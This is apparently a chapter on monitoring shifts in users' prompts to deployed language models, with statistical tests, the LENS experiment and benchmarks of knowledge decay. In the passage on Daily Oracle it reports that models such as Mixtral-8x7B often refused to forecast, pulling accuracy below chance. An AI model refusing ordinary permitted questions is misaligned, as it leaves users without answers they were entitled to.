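A company can detect a change in its users' prompts by comparing a recent sample with an older one. Nobody has to grade the model's answers, so a computer can repeat the comparison every day on far more conversations than people could read. The company first chooses a reference period, then converts the prompts into a form a computer can compare, measures how much the two samples differ, and checks whether chance alone could explain the difference.

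The reference period should be one in which traffic was typical and the model performed acceptably. If the accounting assistant's reference were the week of the tax deadline, every ordinary week would look like a shift. The reference also has to stay fixed. Suppose the share of hard prompts rises by one percentage point a week. A company that compares each week only with the week before may never notice, even though the share would rise from 20% to 50% in 30 weeks.

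One way to convert prompts is to sort them into categories. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Engineers can't read users' prompts, so a language model labels each one inside a protected environment, and only the labels leave it. The model labels each prompt on 17 dimensions, such as purpose, subject and tone, and ordinary software labels it on four more, such as language and word count.

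Vague categories are a problem because a model may label similar prompts differently. To find them, Levit and colleagues had a model write prompts from sets of labels, then labelled those prompts again and compared the new labels with the original ones. Merging, splitting and redefining categories cut the mismatch by 44%. The labelling model also has to stay the same, but Arena's changed.

The other way is to compute an embedding of each prompt, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) compares three ways to do this. The oldest, TF-IDF, weights each word by how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is elsewhere, so it misses the similarity between "my card was declined" and "payment refused", which share no words. BERT, a language model, takes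 each word's context into account and can give the two phrases similar lists.

### Comparing categories

For categories, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

**PSI = sum over all categories of (q − p) × ln(q / p)**

Each category contributes (q − p) × ln(q/p) to the total, where p is its share in the reference period, q is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. When the accounting assistant's prompts shift from 80% easy and 20% hard to half and half, the easy prompts contribute (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.14 and the hard ones (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.27. The total, rounded only after adding, is 0.42, which is above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

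PSI is the same in both directions, so a move from 50/50 back to 80/20 also scores 0.42. If easy prompts grew from 80% to 95%, PSI would be 0.23 and set off the alarm, even though the assistant's success rate would have risen from 82% to 88%.

The formula can't be computed when a category is missing from one of the samples, because it then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each mix with the average of the two. It is half the sum of p × ln(p/m) plus half the sum of q × ln(q/m), where m is a category's average share. Levit and colleagues divide this by ln 2 and take the square root, which gives a distance between 0 and 1. For the accounting assistant's shift, the distance is 0.27.

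Even two samples of prompts from the same month differ a little, so the company needs to know how large a PSI chance alone could produce. A permutation test estimates this. Suppose the company has 500 prompts from January and 500 from June. It pools all 1,000, splits them at random into two groups of 500, computes the PSI between the groups, and repeats this a thousand times. These random splits would almost always give a PSI below 0.03, so chance can't plausibly explain 0.42. If a few users or scripts send many similar prompts, as in WildChat, the company should keep each user's prompts together when it splits them.

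A statistically significant shift may still be tiny. With a million prompts in each sample, a rise in hard prompts from 20% to 20.2% would be significant, but it would lower the accounting assistant's performance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Levit and colleagues also shuffle, but they do it to estimate how far apart two unrelated mixes would be. They randomly reassign the observed shares to the categories 50,000 times. Their score is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes that match no better than the shuffled ones. It measures how closely two mixes agree, but not whether chance could explain the difference. Microsoft's old hand-made test set for Excel scored 0.28 against a week of real traffic in April 2026, so it poorly represented what users were asking for.

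### Comparing embeddings

Categories can reveal only the changes that somebody thought to make a category for. Tests on embeddings don't have this limitation. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares average similarities:

**MMD² = average similarity between two old prompts + average similarity between two new prompts − 2 × average similarity between an old prompt and a new one**

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares three averages: the similarity of old prompts to each other, of new prompts to each other, and of old prompts to new ones. The similarity of two prompts is usually exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between their embeddings and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. MMD² is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third. If nothing has changed, the averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If they are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.6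 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. A permutation test then shows how often random splits of the combined prompts reach that value.

Another test is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. It is trained on half of each sample and then predicts which period each remaining prompt came from. If the two periods are alike, it should be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-out prompts, half from each period, 540 correct predictions would be good evidence of a shift, because chance alone would produce that many or more less than 1% of the time. An engineer can also read the prompts that the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what has changed. But the classifier may rely on something trivial, such as the year in a pasted invoice.

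Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on images in their influential paper *Failing Loudly*. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by rotating images, adding noise or removing most examples of one class, and then tried many combinations of representation and test. The best representation was the output of a classifier already trained to recognise the images. They ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each number in that output. This test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples.

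This method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The classifier that distinguished old images from new ones detected only 21% with 100 images, but 67% with 10,000. Shifts that affected few images were harder to detect. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of shifts that altered every image and 25% of those that altered a tenth of them. A new kind of request that makes up a small share of prompts could also go unnoticed in a small sample.

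Tests of shift detection on text have often used shifts that are easier to detect than those in real traffic. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) presents an IBM tool that learns what a reference set of texts looks like and flags texts that don't fit. With its best set-up overall, the tool distinguished insurance reviews from news articles with 95% accuracy, but insurance reviews from restaurant reviews with only 82%. Questions sent to one accounting assistant in two different months would probably be more alike than either pair. The tool also hides one word at a time and recomputes the score to show which words made a text look unusual.

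*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a more recent test, which pools both samples and counts how many reference texts have another reference text as their nearest neighbour. If the samples are the same size and there is no shift, about half should. The test performed about as well as MMD-type methods at detecting machine-written text and false statements by language models. Those tasks differ from tracking users' prompts over months, so the result doesn't show which test is best for that purpose.

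### Four measures of change in text

Seegmiller and Preum measured shifts in WildChat with four scores, most of which other researchers had designed for other purposes.

**MAUVE**, originally a way to compare machine-written text with human text, can also compare old prompts with new ones. It groups the prompts' embeddings into clusters and calculates the shares of the old prompts and of the new prompts that fall into each cluster. It then blends the two sets of shares in varying proportions, measures how far each set is from each blend, and summarises the results as the area under a curve. A score of 1 means that the two sets match, and a score near 0 means that they hardly overlap. MAUVE responds when a kind of prompt appears, disappears or becomes more or less common, but it misses changes within a cluster. If short and long questions about invoices fall into the same cluster, a shift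 from one to the other won't affect the score.

The **Δ-score** (delta score) is the probability that a randomly chosen new prompt is at least as typical of the old prompts as a randomly chosen old one. A prompt is typical if its embedding is similar to those of the old prompts in general. A score of 0.5 indicates no shift, and lower scores mean that the new prompts are less typical. The score can reveal requests unlike anything users sent before, but it can miss a change in the proportions of familiar requests. For example, if half the old prompts were about passwords and half about invoices, and all the new ones are about invoices, the new prompts may be as typical of the old set as the old prompts were, so the score could stay near 0.5.

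**Perplexity** measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is exp(−average log-probability per token), so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Seegmiller and Preum trained a model on old prompts and measured its perplexity on new ones. Unfamiliar wording should raise perplexity, but the model had already learned from vast amounts of text before this training, so few prompts may be unfamiliar to it.

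**BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the sequences of one to four words in one set of prompts also occur in the other, with a penalty for differences in length. A higher score means more overlap. BLEU detects new vocabulary and phrasing but does not measure meaning, so it finds no overlap between "I forgot my password" and "can't log in", although both can describe the same problem. If everybody uses the same template, the overlap stays high even when the questions inside it change.

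Seegmiller and Preum also computed each score for 72 pairs of random samples from WildChat to see what values it takes without a shift. MAUVE separated the shifted pairs from the random ones most clearly, while perplexity hardly separated them at all. None of the four scores depends on the model's answers or on whether they were right.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If a company runs it on a fresh sample every day, it should expect 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing 21 dimensions separately every day would produce about one false alarm a day. The Bonferroni correction accounts for the 21 dimensions by dividing the 5% by 21, but this makes real shifts harder to detect and doesn't correct for repeating the tests every day.

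Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records that didn't change. The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The alarms were largely due to the small daily samples. PSI compared the shares of records in ten bins, and with only 50 records, chance alone gives a PSI of about 0.18 for each feature. With 14 features, at least one will nearly always pass the alarm threshold of 0.2.

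The KS test raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. When Singh added up to 20 years to people's ages, it detected the change on up to 90% of days. MMD with its default settings also gave few false alarms, but it almost never detected the change in ages. Singh says the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it, so the software may already have applied a correction. These tests used 200 census records a day, and a sample of that size won't always be enough to detect a shift in prompts.

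Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. A simple one works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the accounting assistant's mix has moved from 80/20 to 50/50. Each hard prompt multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each easy one multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the mix is still 80/20, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is then at most one in twenty, however long the monitor runs (Ville's inequality). If the mix has become 50/50, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 13 prompts.

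This guarantee makes late shifts slower to detect. While the mix stays at 80/20, the stake usually shrinks, and after 100 prompts it is typically down to a few billionths. A shift that begins then takes around 100 more prompts to detect. A method called CUSUM detects late shifts quickly because it resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But it will eventually raise a false alarm, and the company can only choose how rare such alarms are on average. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the monitoring of language models as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. It also points out that interactions may depend on earlier ones. The simple version of the bet ignores this, so a customer who sends ten hard prompts in a row could trigger an alarm.

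### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

Even a perfect shift detector can't show whether a company's model is doing worse. Suppose the accounting assistant succeeds on 90% of prompts about passwords or invoices, but only 10% of prompts about faulty bank feeds. At first, 70% of prompts are about passwords, 28% about invoices and 2% about bank feeds. The table compares two possible changes in this mix.

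| Change in the mix | PSI | Alarm at 0.2? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords fall to 28%, invoices rise to 70% | 0.77 | Yes | Stays at 88.4% |
| Bank feeds rise to 10%, the rest shrink in proportion | 0.14 | No | Falls to 82% |

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real data too. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier was no less accurate. They also found a significant difference between the training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes lean slightly differently, and this shift looked harmless as well.

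The same drift in inputs can be almost harmless for one frozen model and damaging for another, as *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) shows mathematically. A large part of the effect depends on how steeply a model's output changes in the direction the inputs are moving. The experiments used sensor readings and power consumption, but the same principle applies to chatbots that differ in how well they cope with long documents.

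The cause of a shift also matters. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same change in the data can come from a different population or from a fault in the software that prepares it. If a bug cut off half of every attached ledger, the accounting assistant's prompts would look shorter even though its customers hadn't changed.

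Feedback from users can show which categories deserve the most attention. Levit and colleagues analysed 5,293 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Seven of the 21 dimensions predicted the ratings reliably, including purpose, subject and word count, while most of the others had almost no predictive value. In a separate set of questions about Excel files, those that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling got more thumbs-down than average. The differences were small enough to be chance, but they led the team to discover that the software had been leaving some of this information out of what the model received, to save space. After the team restored it, 8 of 20 sampled failures became satisfactory answers.

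### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and should allow continuous checking without more false alarms. Their method tracks errors instead of inputs. It needs graded answers from the reference period and a stream of newly graded ones, and it works like this:

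1. Estimate the error rate in the reference period and add a margin for chance, which gives an upper bound.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in errors that the company can accept.
3. After each new batch of grades, compute the average error rate since monitoring began and subtract a margin that remains valid however often anyone checks. This gives a lower bound.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

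Suppose the accounting assistant failed on 18% of 4,000 graded conversations in the reference period. With a 5% risk of error, the margin is about 2 points, so the upper bound on its error rate is 20%. Adding a tolerance of 5 points gives a threshold of 25%, and the alarm goes off once the company can be confident that the average error rate since launch is above it. Swapping questions about passwords for questions about invoices would trigger the alarm only by chance.

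Because the monitor tracks the average error rate since launch, it is slow to detect changes that come late. If the assistant runs for a year with an error rate of 18%, which then jumps to 30%, and traffic is the same every month, the true average takes more than eight months to rise by 5 points. To catch late changes, a company would have to restart the monitor regularly or use a method based on recent errors.

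Grading is also expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer human grades. It adds a larger set of answers graded by another model and uses the human grades to correct that model's bias. The paper tests the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the method used one correct entry from the answer key and 15 entries made by a model. From step 200, the test switched to questions that a larger model had also got wrong. The true average error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the version that used only the correct entries raised it at 530.

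That is a long delay for such a severe shift, especially since the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit on false alarms or a milder shift would make the delay longer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows mathematically, for a similar method, that a smaller increase in error leads to a longer expected delay.

Some methods need no correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to detect rising error from unlabelled data, because traditional shift tests can't separate harmful changes from benign ones. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions about the deployed model that are hard to check. In their image experiment, one such method raised no alarm, while theirs responded about 160 steps after errors passed the limit.

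*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models instead of the distance between old and new data. This method should ignore many harmless shifts, since models that handle the new inputs well will mostly agree. But models can make the same mistakes, as they did on the programming-contest problems, so a monitor based on disagreement could miss a rise in requests that models get wrong in the same way.

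Rabanser and colleagues suggest a compromise that requires grading only a few answers. A classifier picks out the inputs that look least like the old ones, and a person checks the model's answers to them. In their experiments, checking 0.1% to 1% of the inputs was enough to approximate the model's accuracy on the new data well. For the accounting assistant, the selected prompts might all be about bank feeds, and the staff would soon find that the assistant fails on most of them. To know the effect on the overall success rate, they would still have to work out how common such prompts are.

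## What happens when an unchanged model meets later users' questions?

Seegmiller and Preum measured shifts in WildChat's prompts and, in an experiment called LENS, tested how those shifts affect models' answers. They imitated a company that trains a model on its existing users' prompts and then serves different people, or the same people later.

They took about 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, dated April 2023 to May 2024, and kept the first prompt and the first reply of each. They divided these in three ways:

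- **By time.** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal batches, which they call months. A model learns from prompts up to one month, and the test prompts come from a later month.
- **By user group.** They grouped users by when they first appeared (early, middle or late) and by how many prompts they sent a day (low, medium or high). Eight of the nine groups had enough data. A model learns from one group and then answers another group's prompts.
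- **By place.** They used nine cities and regions, including California, Michigan, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, again with one for training and another for the test.

These divisions produce 64, 56 and 72 pairings of training and test data, or 192 in total. The pairings share 27 training sets, and Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small open models on each set: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The resulting 81 models learned to imitate the replies that OpenAI's models had originally given. (The paper's figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts a set again for every pairing that uses it. The 27 sets contain at most 225,000 prompts.)

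Seegmiller and Preum then compared each model with what they call an oracle, which starts from the same base model but is trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. If the test prompts come from Paris, for example, the oracle has trained on other prompts from Paris, while the model being compared may have trained on prompts from Tokyo. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

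The table shows the averages for the three base models. On MAUVE, where 1 is a perfect match, random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Division | Training prompts per model | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10,000 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 10,000 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 5,000 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

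The paper's abstract summarises these results as a "73% average loss". This is the average share of head-to-head comparisons that the models lost (44%, 87% and 88%), not a 73% drop in the quality of their answers. If GPT-4o had judged the oracle's answer very slightly better every time, the loss rate would have been 100%, even if users could hardly tell the answers apart.

If 16% of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as its oracle would lose 42% and win 42%. The comparisons over time came fairly close to this, with 44% losses and 37% wins. Excluding ties, the oracle won about 54% of the comparisons over time, but 98–99% of those between user groups and between places.

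The losses grew as the gap in time widened. For example, Qwen2.5-7B trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won about 30%. With 100 prompts, a single result like this has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, but the average over many pairings shows the same trend.

### Does LENS show that an unchanged model gets worse?

LENS compares two models on the same prompts, rather than one model's answers to old and new prompts. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on January's prompts and 70 on June's, while an oracle trained on newer data scores 75 on June's. The model will lose most of its comparisons in June even though its own score has risen. The results therefore show how much a model gains from training data that better matches its users. A company deciding whether to retrain needs to know this, but the results don't show whether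 the old model's success rate has fallen.

The results for time also aren't comparable with the other two. An oracle for month 6 is trained on a sample of data from months 0 to 6, while the model it's compared with may have been trained on data from months 0 to 5. About six-sevenths of the oracle's training data then comes from the same months as the other model's. The oracles for user groups and places share no source with the models they're compared with. The overlap in the time comparison could explain much of the difference between 44% and 87%, so the table doesn't show that new users matter more than the passage of time.

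The size of the shift also doesn't reliably predict the size of the loss. By MAUVE, prompts differ least between user groups and most between places, yet models trained on one group's prompts lose about as often as models trained on one place's. Prompts from Tokyo and California have a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for prompts from different times, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's. A company that measured 0.54 in its own traffic couldn't tell from these results whether to expect a small or large loss.

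The near-total defeats between groups and places can't be explained by some models being better in general, because every group and place supplies both an oracle and its opponents. A model that was better at everything would win both as an oracle and as an opponent, which would pull the average back towards even.

One possible explanation is that a few heavy users dominate some of the samples. Both of the paper's examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed story". Seegmiller and Preum suggest that cultural and linguistic differences separate the regions, but these examples look more like the habits of one or two people in each. (One of the examples from Paris is in French, although the data was supposed to be English only.)

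Heavy users often reuse templates, which could have a similar effect. Seegmiller and Preum's main example of a later prompt is a template that asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Hicke and Tomlinson list the same template as the second most common in a later, larger release of WildChat. An oracle that has seen a template hundreds of times can give exactly the kind of answer it calls for, while its opponent may never have seen it. Limiting how many prompts each user could contribute would show how much of the loss comes from such cases.

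Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE between random samples, but they didn't report how often a model loses to an oracle when both learn from random samples. That control would also have been useful, because it would show how much of the loss rate comes from the set-up. GPT-4o was the only judge, and language models used as judges can favour an answer for its style or position. A bias towards the oracle's position would probably have affected the comparisons over time too, but those came out nearly even, so it is unlikely to explain the other results by itself. A second judge, or prompts with answers that a computer can check, would still make the results more convincing.

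Finally, the models are small and learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 or 10,000 examples, so they depend heavily on what those examples contain. The 14-billion-parameter model lost to its oracle about as often as the 7-billion one did. Because its oracle was also larger, this shows that well-matched data was as valuable to the bigger model, but not whether the bigger model coped better with new users. Leading commercial models learn from far more varied material, so their losses could be much smaller.

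The findings apply best to the case Seegmiller and Preum have in mind, a small specialised model with its own users. If the accounting company had fine-tuned such a model on prompts from its first customers, mostly freelancers, it would have good reason to retrain the model when larger firms began signing up.

### Questions about newer events

A more direct way to test an unchanged model is to ask it questions about events from different dates. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) did this with a test called Daily Oracle, which is unrelated to the oracles in LENS. Every day, language models write questions from six news articles, such as what the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone would be as of May 2024. Another step filters out questions that are too obvious or that people could have answered before the article appeared. The study used 16,783 true-or-false questions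 and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

Between the start and the end of the period, the average accuracy of eight models without internet access fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. These are drops of about 14 and 7 percentage points. The paper's headline figures of 21.55% and 11.33% are the same drops as percentages of the starting accuracy. Guessing would score 50% on true-or-false questions, so by the end the models did almost no better than guessing on them.

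GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023, correctly answered 71% of multiple-choice questions about 2020 and 52% of those about 2024. Models usually lost some accuracy on more recent events even when those events came before the end of their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in April 2024, scored 78% on events of 2021 and 69% on events of 2023. Dai and colleagues think this is because the training data contained less about recent news.

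After the cutoff, the questions also require forecasting. All of them are worded as predictions, but a model can answer the earlier ones from memory. Some models refused to forecast, and Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Mixtral-8x7B refused so often that its yearly average on true-or-false questions fell to 36%, well below chance, so part of the fall came from refusals rather than wrong predictions.

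Newer models answer questions about recent events much more accurately, but their accuracy can also fall much further. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 financial questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. A typical question asks on which day in August 2024 the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close, with four dates to choose from. The mix of subjects and sources is the same every month. The questions refer to particular dates, so their right answers never change, and a fall in accuracy isn't concept drift in the strict sense.

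GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 50.2 points lower on questions from June to September 2026 than on those from September to December 2025. In a similar comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell 46.8 points, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only 10.1. Gemini averaged about 35% over the whole period, while Astra averaged about 62%. Guessing would score 25%, so Gemini's accuracy had little room to fall, and its smaller drop doesn't mean that it stays up to date better. A company that chose a model for its detailed knowledge of recent events could see a larger drop than one that chose a model with less of that knowledge.

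The drop is more sudden in some subjects than in others. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events to find the points at which a model's accuracy changes, and from these estimates when its training data ends. In medicine, however, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found a roughly steady decline, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. The newer a clinical guideline was, the less often models chose the answer that matched it, probably because other texts have cited the older guidelines many times and few mention the newest. An unchanged model's success rate could therefore fall if doctors began to ask it about more recent guidelines, even if all of those guidelines predated the cutoff.

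### How much does retrieval recover?

If the model lacks newer facts, supplying them should help. In one test by Dai and colleagues, a search program gave the model five articles published before the event in question. Recent articles usually improved accuracy, but accuracy still declined over the years, and old articles could make a model do worse than it did with none. In another test, the model received the article that the question was based on. Accuracy then approached 90%, which suggests that most of the earlier loss came from missing information.

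Most models still did slightly worse on later questions even when given the right article. Dai and colleagues blame outdated "internal representations", meaning that the models have learned an older picture of the world and its language. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that small models read edited Wikipedia passages less accurately. But the questions may also have changed, for instance because Dai and colleagues used newer models to write them from late 2024.

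The test using five articles from before an event understates how much live search can help with questions about past events, because those articles can't contain the outcome. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested models on recent news with and without web search. Without it, they answered 3.5–21.5% of the questions correctly, and some of those answers came from reasoning rather than knowledge of the event. Switching off search lowered accuracy by 17 to 74.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

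Search results can also include outdated pages. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it received only correct documents. Adding outdated documents lowered this to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of naturally occurring distractions lowered it to 55.6%. With the most harmful set of deliberately misleading documents, accuracy was 34.0%. Filtering the documents first raised accuracy from 34.0% to 43.1% in that case, but didn't help when the only problem was outdated documents.

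For the accounting assistant, uploading a new page about refunds may not be enough. If the old page stays in the collection, the assistant may find both and use the wrong one.

### Harder questions or lost memories?

A model can score lower on newer questions even if they are no harder, because it may have seen the older ones during training, along with their answers, and remember them. Suppose a model can work out 60% of all puzzles, old or new, and also remembers the answers to half of the old ones. It will solve 80% of the old puzzles (the half it remembers, plus 60% of the rest) but only 60% of the new ones.

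Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Puzzling-Bench* with puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles and confirm the right answer. Nine models from 2025 and 2026 all scored lower on 56 puzzles posted in May and June 2026 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The drops ranged from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. Because there were so few new puzzles, only the three largest drops were clearly more than chance would explain.

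If memory were the whole explanation, the three models whose training data extended into June 2026 should have lost less, because that data could have included the new puzzles. One of the three had the smallest fall of all the models tested, and another had the largest. But training data doesn't necessarily include everything published before its cutoff, and a model doesn't necessarily retain everything in it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the two explanations. Scores also didn't fall steadily as the puzzles got newer. Six of the nine models did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier.

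Rewording questions can help identify what the model remembers. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) wrote two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics papers. In one, the model has to fill in words missing from a paper's abstract. In the other, it has to solve a new problem that is based on a theorem from the paper and takes at least five steps.

On the fill-in questions, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after their cutoff. Three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on questions made in the same way from an earlier collection of papers. On the new problems, eight models showed no such drop and averaged 2.2 points higher after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results.

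A similar pattern appeared in programming, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on contest problems published after their training cutoff. When another model rewrote the problems so that the same solutions still worked, there was no longer a clear decline. The higher scores on older problems had apparently depended on familiar wording.

For questions about current events, however, rewording only reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 to 5.0 points. This makes sense because a model can't work out who won an election held after its training the way it can work out the solution to an unfamiliar programming problem.

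Zhang and colleagues also examined what a model draws on when it answers. They used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public, and 40 papers from that data. With a technique called influence functions, they estimated how much each training document contributed to an answer. Among 10,000 sampled documents, the original paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the reworded ones. As Zhang and colleagues stress, if a model does no worse on new questions about later papers, that doesn't prove it hadn't trained on the earlier ones.

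Another approach is to give the same questions to an older model whose training ended before any of the events. Since it can't have learned either the earlier or the later answers, a change in its score should reflect the questions themselves. Li and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen2.5, which lost an average of 3.9 points on the questions where Astra lost 50.2. That leaves about 46 points that the questions alone don't seem to explain.

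However, the Qwen models used in this control scored close to 25%, so they were mostly guessing and could hardly have done worse on harder questions. The control makes it unlikely that the later answers were just harder to guess from the options, but it can't rule out that the later questions concerned more obscure facts. The fixed mix of subjects makes a large shift toward obscure facts less likely.

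A second experiment by Li and colleagues separates the two causes more clearly. They asked models to recall the earnings per share that 50 large US companies had reported for particular quarters. Sol was right or close enough for 87% of the results published before its knowledge began to fade, and for 31% of those published afterwards. The control model's accuracy changed much less, so most of Sol's drop came from missing knowledge.

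They then gave the models earlier financial data and asked them to forecast the same earnings. Sol's average error rose from about 0.14% of the share price to 0.30% in the later quarters, but the control model's error rose by about as much, and simple forecasting formulas also did worse. Sol's forecasts therefore got worse mainly because the later quarters were harder to predict, whereas its recall of the same earnings got worse mainly because it lacked the facts.

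Both causes can affect real users because some of their prompts, such as homework exercises and well-known riddles, have answers all over the internet. Suppose the accounting assistant learned from years of public forum posts about one version of the software, and the company then releases a version with different menus. Customers ask the same kinds of questions, and a person with the manual could answer them as quickly as before. Measures of difficulty based on human time or schooling would not change, but the assistant could fail more often.

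## How can success on today's prompts be estimated without grading them all?

By June, the accounting company has thousands of new conversations that nobody has graded, and its graded test set still has January's mix of requests. The simplest way to estimate the assistant's current success rate is to grade a random sample from June. If the assistant succeeds on 70% of requests, 200 grades give an estimate with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,000 grades, which is a lot to repeat every month if an accountant has to check each tax report. The company can avoid some of this work by reusing old grades, using the model's own confidence, having another model do most of the grading, or watching how users react.

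### Reweighting an old test set

If the success rate on each kind of prompt hasn't changed, only the shares in the average need updating. Let p be a kind's share of the old test set, q its share of today's prompts, and s the success rate on it. Today's average is the sum of q × s, which equals the sum of p × (q/p) × s. The company can therefore keep the old test set and weight each graded prompt by q/p, a method called importance weighting.

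Suppose staff graded 1,000 prompts in January, and the assistant succeeded on 720 of the 800 easy ones and 100 of the 200 hard ones. In June, half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Dividing each type's June share by its January share gives a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for each easy January prompt and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each hard one. The weighted successes are 720 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5 = 700, out of a total weight of 1,000. This gives the correct success rate for June, 70%, without grading any new answers.

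The estimate is less precise than the original one, because 200 hard prompts now determine half of it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

**effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)**

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 640 prompts with June's mix. If only 50 of the 1,000 old prompts were hard, each hard prompt would get a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would be 190.

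*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses limiting this instability by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the accounting company's effective sample size rises from 640 to 900, but its estimate becomes 77%, because the weights now correct only part of the change in mix. Another option is to cap the weights, as *CORA* (2026) does when setting the safety threshold for an AI agent that operates phone apps. It gives each old case a weight based on how common its app has become and keeps that weight within fixed limits.

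Reweighting can't handle a kind of prompt that is missing from the old test set. Its p is zero, so q/p is undefined, and there are no examples to weight. The company can still calculate upper and lower limits on overall success. If 10% of June's prompts are about a new payroll feature and the assistant succeeds on 80% of the rest, overall success is between 72% (if it fails on every payroll prompt) and 82% (if it succeeds on them all). Grading 50 payroll conversations would narrow that range far more than grading another 50 about passwords.

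The method also fails if prompts change within a category. If success on hard prompts has dropped from 50% to 40% because they have become harder, the true average in June is 65%, but reweighting still gives 70%. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general problem that weights can be biased when they leave out something that affects performance. For example, weights based only on topic leave out whether customers spread their requirements over several messages.

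### The model's own confidence

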